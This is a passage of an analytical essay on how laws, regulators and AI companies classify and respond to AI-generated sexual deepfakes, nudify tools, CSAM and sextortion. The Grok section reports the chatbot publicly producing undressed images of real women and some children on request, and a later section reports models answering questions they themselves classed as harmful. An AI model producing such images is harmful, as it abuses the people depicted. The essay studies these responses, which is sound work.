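| An invented child, obscene | A crime | Protected, under *Anderegg* |
| An invented child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The ruling concerns only home possession, and the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court had earlier rejected a free-speech defence to a charge of *receiving* obscene images under the same 2003 law, even though the images were anime drawings that showed no real child. The two results are compatible because *Stanley* gives nobody a right to obtain obscene material.

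The judges said they had misgivings about applying the 2002 decision to today's technology. Two of the three wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that artificial images had become almost indistinguishable from photographs and were burdening investigators who search for real victims. They also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of real CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for artificial images might increase demand for real ones as training material. Nobody had given the court evidence of this effect, but if prosecutors could prove it, they could rely on the reasoning in *Osborne*, which permits a ban on possession to shrink the market.

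As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have taken the case to the Supreme Court. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Court needs to clarify the law.

### South Korea draws the line elsewhere

The American limits depend on one country's constitution. South Korea's constitution also protects speech, but the same article forbids speech that violates other people's honour or rights, or undermines public morals. Another article lets legislators restrict a freedom by statute when public welfare requires it, as long as they leave its essence intact.

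South Korean legislators used this power in December 2023 to ban realistic AI-generated video, images and sound from election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The ban applies even to candidates who want to use copies of themselves, and labelling the material as AI-generated is no defence. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. Mendez objected that California's much milder law treated hostile fakes differently from flattering ones. The Korean ban avoids this unequal treatment by forbidding both, but it also forbids many harmless fakes.

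The country also treats depictions of invented children differently. Its law on the sexual exploitation of minors covers depictions that clearly appear to show a child, whether or not the child exists. The Constitutional Court narrowly upheld the law in 2015, so Anderegg's defence would probably have failed there.

Satirists also have less protection. In February 2024 South Korea's internet content regulator ordered a block on a short video that spliced President Yoon Suk Yeol's words into a mock confession that he had governed badly. Its maker had called the speech imaginary in the title. In Minnesota, the word "parody" in a title was enough for judges to decide that the deepfake law did not apply.

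## Unsafe product: moving responsibility to the maker of the tool

A nudify app turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. If the police catch one user, the app stays online for others. Some governments and victims have therefore taken legal action against the company that supplies the tool, arguing that it sold something unsafe or did business unfairly. They don't have to identify the user, and one successful case can stop a tool that thousands of people use.

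### Defects, unfair practices and safety duties

American product liability law lets an injured person claim damages from the maker of a product with a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or a missing warning. With AI tools the argument is usually about design. In many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a filter that blocks requests to undress people, would have prevented the injury. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the company meant harm. But this law developed around physical injuries and damaged property, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for distress alone, which is the main injury from a fake nude. A new European directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

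California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company that breaks another law in the course of business, such as a law against CSAM, also breaks this one. Courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its benefits. Private individuals can sue only if they lost money or property, and most people shown in fake nudes have not. Government lawyers don't have to show such a loss, but fewer than ten local governments in California can bring these cases, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Government lawyers can win an injunction and civil penalties, but not damages for the women in the pictures.

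A safety duty requires a platform to assess the risks of its service in advance and take proportionate steps to reduce them. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 and the European Union's Digital Services Act both impose such duties. The regulator judges the platform's precautions as a whole, so deleting every picture that someone reports does not guarantee compliance, and a platform can comply even if some illegal pictures get through. The usual penalty is a fine, which does not go to the victim.

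### San Francisco sues the websites

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. City officials called the lawsuit the first of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The lawsuit accused the operators of breaking state and federal laws on deepfake, revenge and child pornography, as well as the Unfair Competition Law. Chiu asked the court to remove the sites, permanently bar the operators from this business and impose civil penalties.

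The Express Tribune's *AI undressing websites face legal action as San Francisco files lawsuit* (2024) reports that the complaint also argued the sites did far more harm to consumers than good. The word "consumers" fits the facts awkwardly, because the sites' customers got what they wanted and the people harmed had never used the product. The borrowed laws on sexual images describe the wrong more accurately. Unfair competition law mainly let a public lawyer take the operators to court.

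The city won its first judgment in June 2025. Briver LLC, which had allegedly operated two of the sites, accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). Ten sites had gone offline by then. By February 2026, Chiu had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). In July, the city also told Apple and Google to remove nudify apps from their app stores (Ars Technica, *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores*, 2026). The case against the remaining operators still appears to be open.

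Because Briver settled, the judgment in its case leaves open whether a nudify tool has any legal protection. Richard Tang, the developer of a tool called Deepnude, refused to close it and claimed both immunity under Section 230 and protection as speech, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. The immunity claim looks weak, since the tool itself makes the nude, but the speech claim is more serious. Legal experts warned in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) that the litigation could lead to broader First Amendment challenges.

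### Grok and the regulators

Around the start of 2026, users of X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the Elon Musk company that then owned X. It posted the pictures publicly in the same conversation. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Some of the pictures showed children.

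X at first treated the images as its users' wrongdoing. The Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes its statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X then limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, as the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* notes. That probably reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. In mid-January X said that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

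Governments concentrated on what the company had done, but they used different categories.

| Who acted in 2026 | Category | What the authority is examining or alleged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online safety | Whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images | Investigation since 12 January |
| European Commission | Platform regulation | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Investigation since 26 January |
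| Data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland | Personal data | Whether the companies used people's data lawfully and built in safeguards | Investigations since February |
| California's attorney general | Sexual-image laws and unfair competition | That xAI broke both by making and spreading the images | Investigation on 14 January; order to stop two days later |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Harmful online content | That Grok lacked adequate safeguards | Temporary blocks in January |

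The British case shows how the choice of law can limit what a regulator may investigate. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another or find through a search. It generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok's pictures on X but not the illegal images that people made with the separate Grok app, although the same company supplied both. At most, it could investigate whether the app kept children away from pornography. The data regulator did not face this limit, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anyone posts it. Its investigation covers both how xAI developed Grok and how people use it.

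In October Ofcom narrowed its case against X. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes open pornography on the site, a fault unrelated to the original reports about Grok. After X corrected the fault, Ofcom stopped investigating X's compliance with the duties that specifically protect children, without making any finding on them. The part about illegal content was still open in early December, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If Ofcom finds against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

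The European case rests on a similar duty. The Digital Services Act obliges X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission appears not to have reached a decision by early December.

In the United States, attorneys general from 35 jurisdictions wrote to xAI in January to demand stronger safeguards. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York that month over sexual images of her. Her lawyers argued that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed, which made hers a product claim in the strict sense.

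The national blocks were much faster. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok when Ofcom opened its investigation, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*, and both restored access within weeks after X promised safeguards. But a block also stops people from using the chatbot for harmless tasks, such as checking a recipe or writing a letter. Musk accused Grok's critics of wanting an excuse for censorship. That complaint is somewhat persuasive against a block on the whole service, but much less so against an order to stop Grok from generating undressed images of people.

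### Banning the tool itself

Britain and the European Union have also banned nudification tools outright. New British criminal offences cover people who make or supply them, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offences in October. These offences go further than England's offence of creating a sexual deepfake, because the supplier can be guilty as well as the customer.

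The European ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which regulates AI systems much as other European laws regulate machinery or toys. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, calls non-consensual intimate material "sexual violence and abuse". Legislators used the sexual-abuse category to explain the harm and product law to decide who must prevent it.

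The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers CSAM. A company may not supply a system for making this material in either of two situations, which Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out:

- making it is the system's intended purpose; or
- the system foreseeably and repeatably makes it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

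An ordinary nudify site fails the first test. A general chatbot such as Grok has to meet the second, which resembles the American question of whether a safer alternative design was available. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse. A company must also respond when it learns that users have bypassed these safeguards.

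The ban is narrower than the public complaint about Grok. It does not cover realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis, and a woman shown in one of those would need to rely on another category, such as data protection or a national right to her image.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudify business with an annual turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined no more than €140,000. An order to leave the European market may worry such a business more, if it can be enforced.

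National authorities handle most of the enforcement, alongside the Commission's AI Office. Victims can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. Those companies are much easier to find than the operator of an anonymous website. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

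*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on asking users to tick a box confirming that they had consent. Under the regulation, a tool intended for intimate images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture, and a box ticked by the person who uploaded it is weak evidence of that consent.

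Mantzarlis and a colleague also uploaded a photorealistic picture of an invented person to ten sites. None refused it over its content, and six returned a nude for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people and the picture showed nobody real. The journalists could not ethically upload a stranger's photograph, so they suggest that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or test them with photographs donated by volunteers.

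### Whether a chatbot's output is speech or a product

American companies can argue in their defence that an AI model's output is speech, an argument that matters less in Europe. The best-known dispute about it involved text. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product.

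Character Technologies replied that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. It relied on older cases in which courts rejected claims that a song or a game had led someone to suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations.

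The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. One trial judge's preliminary decision doesn't bind other courts, and they may well disagree about whether the output is speech.

The distinction between design and ideas is also harder to apply to a nudify tool. A company can add an age check without considering what its chatbot says, but the defect in a nudify tool is that it produces sexual images of real people, so it can't be described separately from those images. A company could argue that a duty to filter them restricts content and so triggers strict scrutiny. The state would have a good answer if the duty covered only realistic intimate images made without consent. Several state supreme courts have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, and fake sexual images of real children may have no constitutional protection. A general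 duty to prevent offensive or upsetting output would be much harder to defend.

### Lawful uses and open models

Makers of general-purpose tools object that they cannot answer for everything their customers do. American courts faced the same objection in copyright cases over video recorders. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who copied television programmes illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that companies could be liable for distributing file-sharing software to promote infringement. Under that approach a nudify site would be liable, but the maker of a general image generator probably would not.

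The European ban goes further, because a lawful purpose doesn't excuse a company that ignores a misuse it could foresee. But it requires only reasonable safeguards, and it allows lawful uses such as virtual fitting rooms and medical images. How good the safeguards must be is hard to decide. The ban's text requires them to "reliably prevent" the forbidden images, while the explanatory part of the regulation allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. A company that blocks 99% of requests for such images might meet the second standard but not the first. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people, but that users can get round the blocks.

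Open models raise a different objection. Once a developer releases a model such as Stable Diffusion for download, anyone can run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned that holding developers liable for every misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. Koever explains that the new rules address this concern by treating a deliberately modified model as a new system and holding the person who modified it responsible.

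That solution works reasonably well for commercial nudifiers. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even if Alibaba did nothing wrong, each site supplies its own system and has to obey the ban. The rule is less effective against an anonymous person who uploads a stripped-down model to a file-sharing site and disappears.

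### The user's own responsibility

If the insurance worker's colleague can blame the app, he may seem less responsible for choosing her photograph and showing the result to the office. American product law gives some support to this worry. A manufacturer can argue that a user's deliberate wrongdoing was the real cause of an injury, so a victim's lawyer has good reason to emphasise the product's design and say little about the user. This argument is unlikely to protect a nudify site from liability, because the wrongdoing is the service the site offers.

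Holding the company responsible doesn't legally excuse the user. The Lancaster families sued unidentified AI companies after the two boys had already gone through juvenile court. The EU regulation also doesn't affect prosecutions or victims' own claims. But the AI Act's ban on using a system to make these images doesn't apply to private individuals acting for purely personal reasons. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement therefore falls outside the ban, and whether he has committed an offence depends on his country's criminal law.

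## Does the category cause the response?

A harm category and a response often arrive together, but that doesn't prove that one causes the other. A prosecutor who already wants a long sentence may look for a category that allows one. A horrifying case may also attract both a serious name and a serious punishment simply because people are horrified. The argument that the category makes a difference of its own has four premises and a conclusion:

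1. A new misuse can fit several harm categories.
2. The first category that people accept directs reports to particular institutions.
3. Those institutions use the remedies they have.
4. Early choices persist.
5. Therefore, the choice of category changes what happens to victims and offenders.

Sextortion is a good test of this argument because American prosecutors dealt with it for years without a federal law that named it. The offender usually gets a sexual picture of the victim and threatens to publish it unless the victim sends more.

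### One crime under many statutes

*Sextortion* (2016), by researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, was by their account the first in-depth study of the problem. They searched for "sextortion" and related terms in news databases for all 50 states and in a database of legal opinions. They kept only cases in which someone used a computer network to demand sexual images or acts, and left out blackmailers who only wanted money. They found 78 cases, 63 of them federal, 12 in state courts and three abroad. The authorities had identified 1,397 victims, and the researchers thought the true number was between 3,000 and 6,500.

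The cases leave little doubt that similar conduct can fit several categories. Prosecutors charged sexual exploitation of children in 43 cases, interstate extortion in 29, stalking in nine, and computer hacking or identity theft in 12. Many offenders faced more than one of these charges.

Coercing a child into making sexual images carried at least 15 years in prison, while extortion by threatening someone's reputation carried at most two years for each offence. No federal law clearly covered the sexual side of the extortion when the victim was an adult. Excluding one life sentence, the median sentence was 288 months in cases with victims under 18 and 40 months in cases with only adult victims. The median federal sentence for in-person sexual abuse was 120 months, according to Brookings' companion paper, *Closing the sextortion sentencing gap*.

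The court mattered too. Federal sentences averaged 349 months, again without the life sentence, and state sentences averaged 88. The state figure comes from only six cases. The two papers describe individual offenders whose sentences are hard to reconcile:

| Offender | Victims | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Simone | At least 22 boys, by prosecutors' estimate | State charges in Rhode Island | 1 year in prison, 2 in home confinement |
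| William Koch | 20 boys | Federal extortion, exploitation of a minor and child pornography charges | 20 years |
| Adam Savader | 15 to 45 women | Federal extortion and stalking | 2½ years |
| Mark Reynolds | One girl | One federal count of possessing child pornography | 14 years |
| Luis Mijangos | About 230 people, 44 of them minors | One federal count of hacking and one of wiretapping | 6 years |

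The gap surely exists partly because judges and legislators regard crimes against children as worse, whatever the charge is called. But Mijangos received less than half of Reynolds's sentence, even though 44 of his victims were minors. The victims' ages seem to have counted for much less without a child pornography charge.

The study has clear weaknesses as evidence that the category causes the response. Only nine cases involved adults alone. The researchers did not match offenders by criminal record, cruelty or strength of evidence, and a search of news reports tends to find the more dramatic prosecutions. They also admit a bias towards substantial criminal penalties. But a minimum of 15 years under one statute and a maximum of two years under another would lead to different sentences even if every judge thought the offenders equally wicked. This is good evidence that institutions use the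 remedies they have.

The evidence also concerns a legal category rather than the word "sextortion". Police, prosecutors and journalists could use that word for all 78 cases, but the sentence in each case still depended on the statute.

### Where reports go and what officials count

Most of the evidence that the first accepted category determines where reports go comes from single cases. In Pikesville, school officials at first treated a forged recording of the principal as evidence of staff misconduct, so they investigated the principal, who was the victim. But a victim can complain to a platform, an employer and the police on the same day, so the first category affects the order in which they act more reliably than whether they act.

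A missing category can also keep a problem out of official statistics. When the Brookings researchers asked the Bureau of Justice Statistics how many sextortion cases there were, the bureau said it could not separate them out because federal data are organised by statute. The Justice Department could identify only a sample of eight cases. Some figures existed for children because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a tip line for reports of child exploitation. The researchers found nothing comparable for adults.

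The researchers argue that a named crime would push the government to keep statistics and would help victims recognise that what is happening to them is illegal, a step Felstiner and colleagues call naming. The statistical benefit is easy to believe, since officials already count offences by statute. The researchers have no data on whether a name would lead more victims to come forward.

### How long early choices last

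Early choices often last for years, but people do change them. England took almost nine years to move its revenge porn offence into the law on sexual offences. Pennsylvania changed its reporting law less than three years after the first tip about Lancaster Country Day School.

Congress took longer to act on sextortion. The Brookings researchers proposed a federal crime in 2016, and two members of Congress, one from each party, soon introduced a bill, as Lawfare's *House Legislation on Sextortion Introduced* reported. It did not pass. In 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to threaten to publish intimate images, but Congress put the new offence in communications law rather than the law on CSAM. According to Daily Citizen's *Senate Introduces 3 Bills Targeting Sextortion*, from a conservative advocacy group, someone who threatens to publish a fake intimate image of a child faces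 up to two and a half years in prison under the 2025 act. A later Senate bill would make threats to distribute CSAM an offence under the CSAM laws, with a maximum of ten years. Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *Stop Sextortion Act* (2025), showed no progress on this bill between its introduction in December 2025 and April 2026.

The premise that early choices persist is therefore too strong. A category lasts until someone with the authority to change it does so, which can take a decade in a legislature but only an afternoon at a company. The possibility of change may hardly matter to a particular victim, because her case will usually be over before the law changes. Criminal laws generally don't apply to acts committed before they took effect, so a better category may help only later victims.

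### What one word can do

The categories discussed so far have legal force, but psychologists have also tested whether a word with no legal effect can change the response people prefer. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students to read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

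In the beast group, 74% of the proposals favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. When the researchers gave 253 adults online reports that differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", the shares were 71% and 54%. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime figures instead.

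The metaphor had to describe the crime and come early in the report. When people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a neutral report, the two groups gave the same answers. In another pair of experiments, the metaphor affected which part of the problem people chose to investigate if it came at the start of the report but not at the end. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* describes later experiments in which the effect also appeared when people chose from a list of policies, and even among those who had forgotten the metaphor.

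Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not repeat these results. They pointed out that the original report contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which might strengthen the effect of the first one. They wrote versions without the other metaphors and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people, the metaphor made no difference to the policies people ranked highest.

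Two of the experiments also measured people's views before they read the report, and support for enforcement rose afterwards whichever version they read. If people react to fake nudes in the same way, a description of what happened may influence them more than the name given to it at the top of the page.

The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). They argued that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. People had rated it as closer to enforcement in 2011, but in new ratings the researchers collected in 2014, people rated it as closer to reform. After the researchers reclassified it, the beast group in the largest of the failed experiments was about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement. But this effect is fragile because it depends on how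 one answer is classified. With the old classification, the difference in their combined data ran in the opposite direction.

They also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more police patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment differed by about 22 points, although in 2011 the researchers had reported that the metaphor could matter more than party.

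A smaller German study also gave a mixed result. Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* and reported a successful replication. However, they left out the quarter of answers that combined enforcement and reform equally, and they tested for a difference only in the predicted direction. When they included those answers, as the original researchers had, the difference was no longer statistically significant. FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in its entry *Metaphors We Think With*, marks the study as successful based on its abstract.

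Together, the experiments suggest that one word may shift people's preferences by a few percentage points, and sometimes not at all. They are only indirect evidence about harm categories, because "beast" is a figure of speech, whereas "bullying" has a definition and usually a procedure for handling it. The participants were also students and online volunteers with no power over crime policy. A moderator or a head teacher might be harder to sway because they know the rules, or easier because they have many other cases to deal with that day.

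### Experiments on names for sexual abuse

A more direct test would describe the same fake nude to everyone, call it "bullying" for some and "sexual abuse" for others, and ask how serious it was and what should happen to the person who made it. Research on sexual abuse has come close to this. *Passive victim* describes experiments that varied whether a woman who had been raped was called a "victim" or a "survivor", but not the name of the crime. Fido, Rushton and colleagues (2024), in *Judgement Differences of Types of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, compared people's reactions to sharing someone's intimate images with their reactions to sending unwanted ones. They changed what the offender did and whether the people involved were famous, so their results cannot show the effect of the name alone.

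Many researchers nevertheless expect the name to matter. *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents* avoids the term "revenge porn" because it implies that the victim did something that deserved revenge. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people who hear the term blame victims more. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a May 2026 review, notes that ten of the studies it covers used "revenge porn" or a similar term. It suggests that this wording may have encouraged participants to blame victims or play down the harm, but leaves testing that to future research. McGlynn and Rackley's case for "image-based sexual abuse" therefore still rests on their argument about what the wrong is, with little experimental evidence that the new name changes how people judge it.

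### Stacked charges

One objection is that the choice of category may seem unimportant, because several categories can apply at once. A prosecutor can charge the same man with extortion, stalking and hacking, and let the court decide which charges hold. Prosecutors in Lancaster similarly combined several offences for each image.

The sextortion cases suggest otherwise. A plea bargain can remove most of the charges, and the sentence then depends on those that remain. Jeremy Sears faced 31 counts, including extortion, computer fraud and identity theft. He pleaded guilty to a single count of producing child pornography and received 15 years, the minimum for that crime. Michael Ford, an American embassy employee in London who had threatened 75 people, pleaded guilty to all 17 counts of cyberstalking, computer fraud and wire fraud against him and received 57 months. Sears's one count was in a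 more severe category, so his sentence was more than three times as long as Ford's.

Stacking charges weakens the argument in one respect. A prosecutor who can bring five kinds of charge doesn't have to guess at the start which will fit, and can drop those that fit badly. That works only if at least one charge fits well. In Lori Drew's case, prosecutors had no sound alternative to the hacking charges, and she went free. Charges that a prosecutor later drops may also affect the outcome, since the risk of a 15-year minimum sentence gives a defendant a strong reason to plead guilty to something else.

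### Choosing the category for its remedy

A more serious objection is that the response explains the category, because people first decide what response they want and then pick a category to justify it. For example, a woman claims copyright in a picture because that claim gets it removed, and federal prosecutors who want a long sentence charge child pornography whenever a victim is under 18.

As the objection says, many people choose a category to get the response they want, but that choice would be pointless if the category had no effect. The woman claims copyright because she expects a platform to treat that claim differently from a complaint about nudity, and X did treat them differently in the audit. The category therefore helps explain why the picture came down, even though she chose it for that purpose.

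People also can't choose a category freely. A woman who did not take the photograph has no honest copyright claim, and a prosecutor cannot charge child pornography if every victim was an adult. Once a category exists, it applies even to people its drafters hardly considered, such as the two boys in Lancaster.

Strategic choice makes the evidence harder to interpret. If prosecutors save the most severe charges for the cruellest offenders, those offenders would have received longer sentences anyway, and a comparison of average sentences will exaggerate the effect of the charge. A better study would compare sextortion cases in which the only victim was 17 with cases in which the only victim had just turned 18. The offenders' conduct should be much the same on average, but child pornography law applies only to the first group. Much shorter sentences in the second group would be strong evidence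 that the legal category caused the difference. The study would need far more cases than the Brookings researchers found, and it would have to account for offenders who deliberately choose victims over 18.

### Money, liability and outrage

A third objection is that companies and officials respond to money, the risk of being sued and public anger, and use categories only to describe their decisions. The closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, seems to support this. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. Within a week the site shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. No court had ruled on which category the site's content belonged to. The provider may have been reacting to the bill, but its reasons are not public.

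Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other websites. For each site, they used the amount of other pornography people posted to estimate how many sexual deepfakes would have appeared if the act had not passed and MrDeepfakes had stayed open. They compared this estimate with the actual weekly number of posts or requests between November 2024 and September 2025.

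Activity rose above the estimates on all three sites, and the researchers found no sign that the sites were removing deepfakes. They conclude that much of the activity had moved, but on one site the increase began before the House vote, and the closure cannot explain that early increase. The researchers also assume that deepfakes would otherwise have followed the same trend as other pornography, which is doubtful because the software for making them was rapidly improving.

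This result weakens the argument's conclusion, at least for victims. A new federal crime let prosecutors bring federal charges against people who published sexual deepfakes, but people on these sites did not publish fewer of them. The study tested the effects of the law's announcement and the loss of one large site. It cannot show whether requiring platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours works, because it ended more than seven months before they had to comply.

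Of the three rival explanations, money is the most independent of categories. A hosting company can drop a customer without deciding whether the customer's pictures are abuse, obscenity or bad for business. But financial pressure has its own limits. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which websites that lost their payment companies switched to cryptocurrency or less reputable advertisers.

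Liability is harder to separate from the category, because a company is liable only under some rule. Platforms fear copyright notices, for example, because copyright law makes it costly to ignore them. In this case, the category affects the response through the threat of liability.

Outrage explains why officials act and how quickly, but it explains less about what they do. Every British regulator faced the anger over Grok's pictures at about the same time in January 2026. Yet the data protection regulator could investigate pictures that people made in the separate Grok app, and Ofcom mostly could not. The public anger was the same in each case, so the difference must come from the laws the two regulators enforce.

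### Separating the label from the law

None of this evidence separates the effect of a category's name from the effect of its legal force. The sextortion study compares statutes, the metaphor experiments compare words, and the audit of X changed both at once. An experiment could vary the name and the legal force independently.

Researchers could give head teachers the same account of a boy who made a fake nude of a classmate. Half would read that the school had received a report of bullying, and half that it had received a report of sexual abuse. Within each group, half would read that the law required them to tell the police, and half that they could decide for themselves. All of them would then say whom they would contact first and what they would do for the girl. If the two categories led to different answers among head teachers who were free to decide, the category itself would affect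 the response. If only the legal duty changed the answers, campaigners would do better to focus on the duty than on the category.

A platform could run a similar test on its moderators, using old complaints so that no real victim would have to wait. It would show them the same complaint under different headings and vary whether the screen displayed a legal deadline. This would measure moderators' decisions directly, whereas a survey of head teachers relies on what they say they would do.

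The dispute over neighbourhood watch shows why both experiments should include a version with no label, and why the researchers should decide how to classify the answers before they see them. The experiments would also need many participants. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and a thousand head teachers are much harder to recruit than a thousand students.

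## How AI companies' policies classify misuse now

An AI company's software has to classify a request for a fake nude before the model answers, often in a fraction of a second. It follows the company's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may not do with its models. A harm taxonomy, a longer structured list of harm categories, usually underlies the policy. Engineers use the taxonomy to score models on safety tests and to train classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories.

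### What the label sets off

The category can affect whether the model refuses, which classifier checks the conversation, what happens to the user's account, whether the company reports the user and whether the user sees an offer of help.

Developers train models to refuse requests in some categories, but a model can classify a request as harmful and still answer it. For *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models a set of questions and, separately, whether each question was harmful. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it classed as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models are now old, but the result shows why a company might not rely on refusals alone.

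Many companies run separate classifiers, which can be stricter in some categories than in others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) describes real-time safeguards that may block an answer. It also names two programmes through which customers working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. A security researcher may get an answer that the safeguards would block for other users. There is no such programme for fake intimate images, which few people could have a good reason to make.

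Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule, but the company can now act against an account on suspicion. The 2025 version applied penalties when the company learned of a violation, according to Rijo's (2026) comparison in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The new version also adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict repeat violators' accounts. OpenAI can withdraw access, and users can appeal. None of the three policies sets a separate penalty for each category, so users cannot tell from them whether a fake nude would lead to a ban sooner than a scam would.

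The category matters most for reports to the authorities. American law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know of it, though it doesn't require them to search for it. Federal law doesn't require comparable reports for fake nudes of adults or cloned voices. If a classifier labels a fake nude of a 16-year-old as one of an adult, the company may still block the picture and warn the user, but it probably won't report it.

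Two companies promise more than the minimum. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI commits to reporting child sexual abuse images and other child sexual abuse conduct. Anthropic reports situations in which a child may be at imminent risk of abuse, and counts everyone under 18 as a child regardless of local law.

The help companies offer also depends on the category. A chatbot that detects talk of suicide can show a helpline number, and Anthropic directs people who ask about elections to accurate voting information. This help goes to the user, but a woman depicted in a fake nude is usually not part of the conversation, so she has to find the company's reporting form herself.

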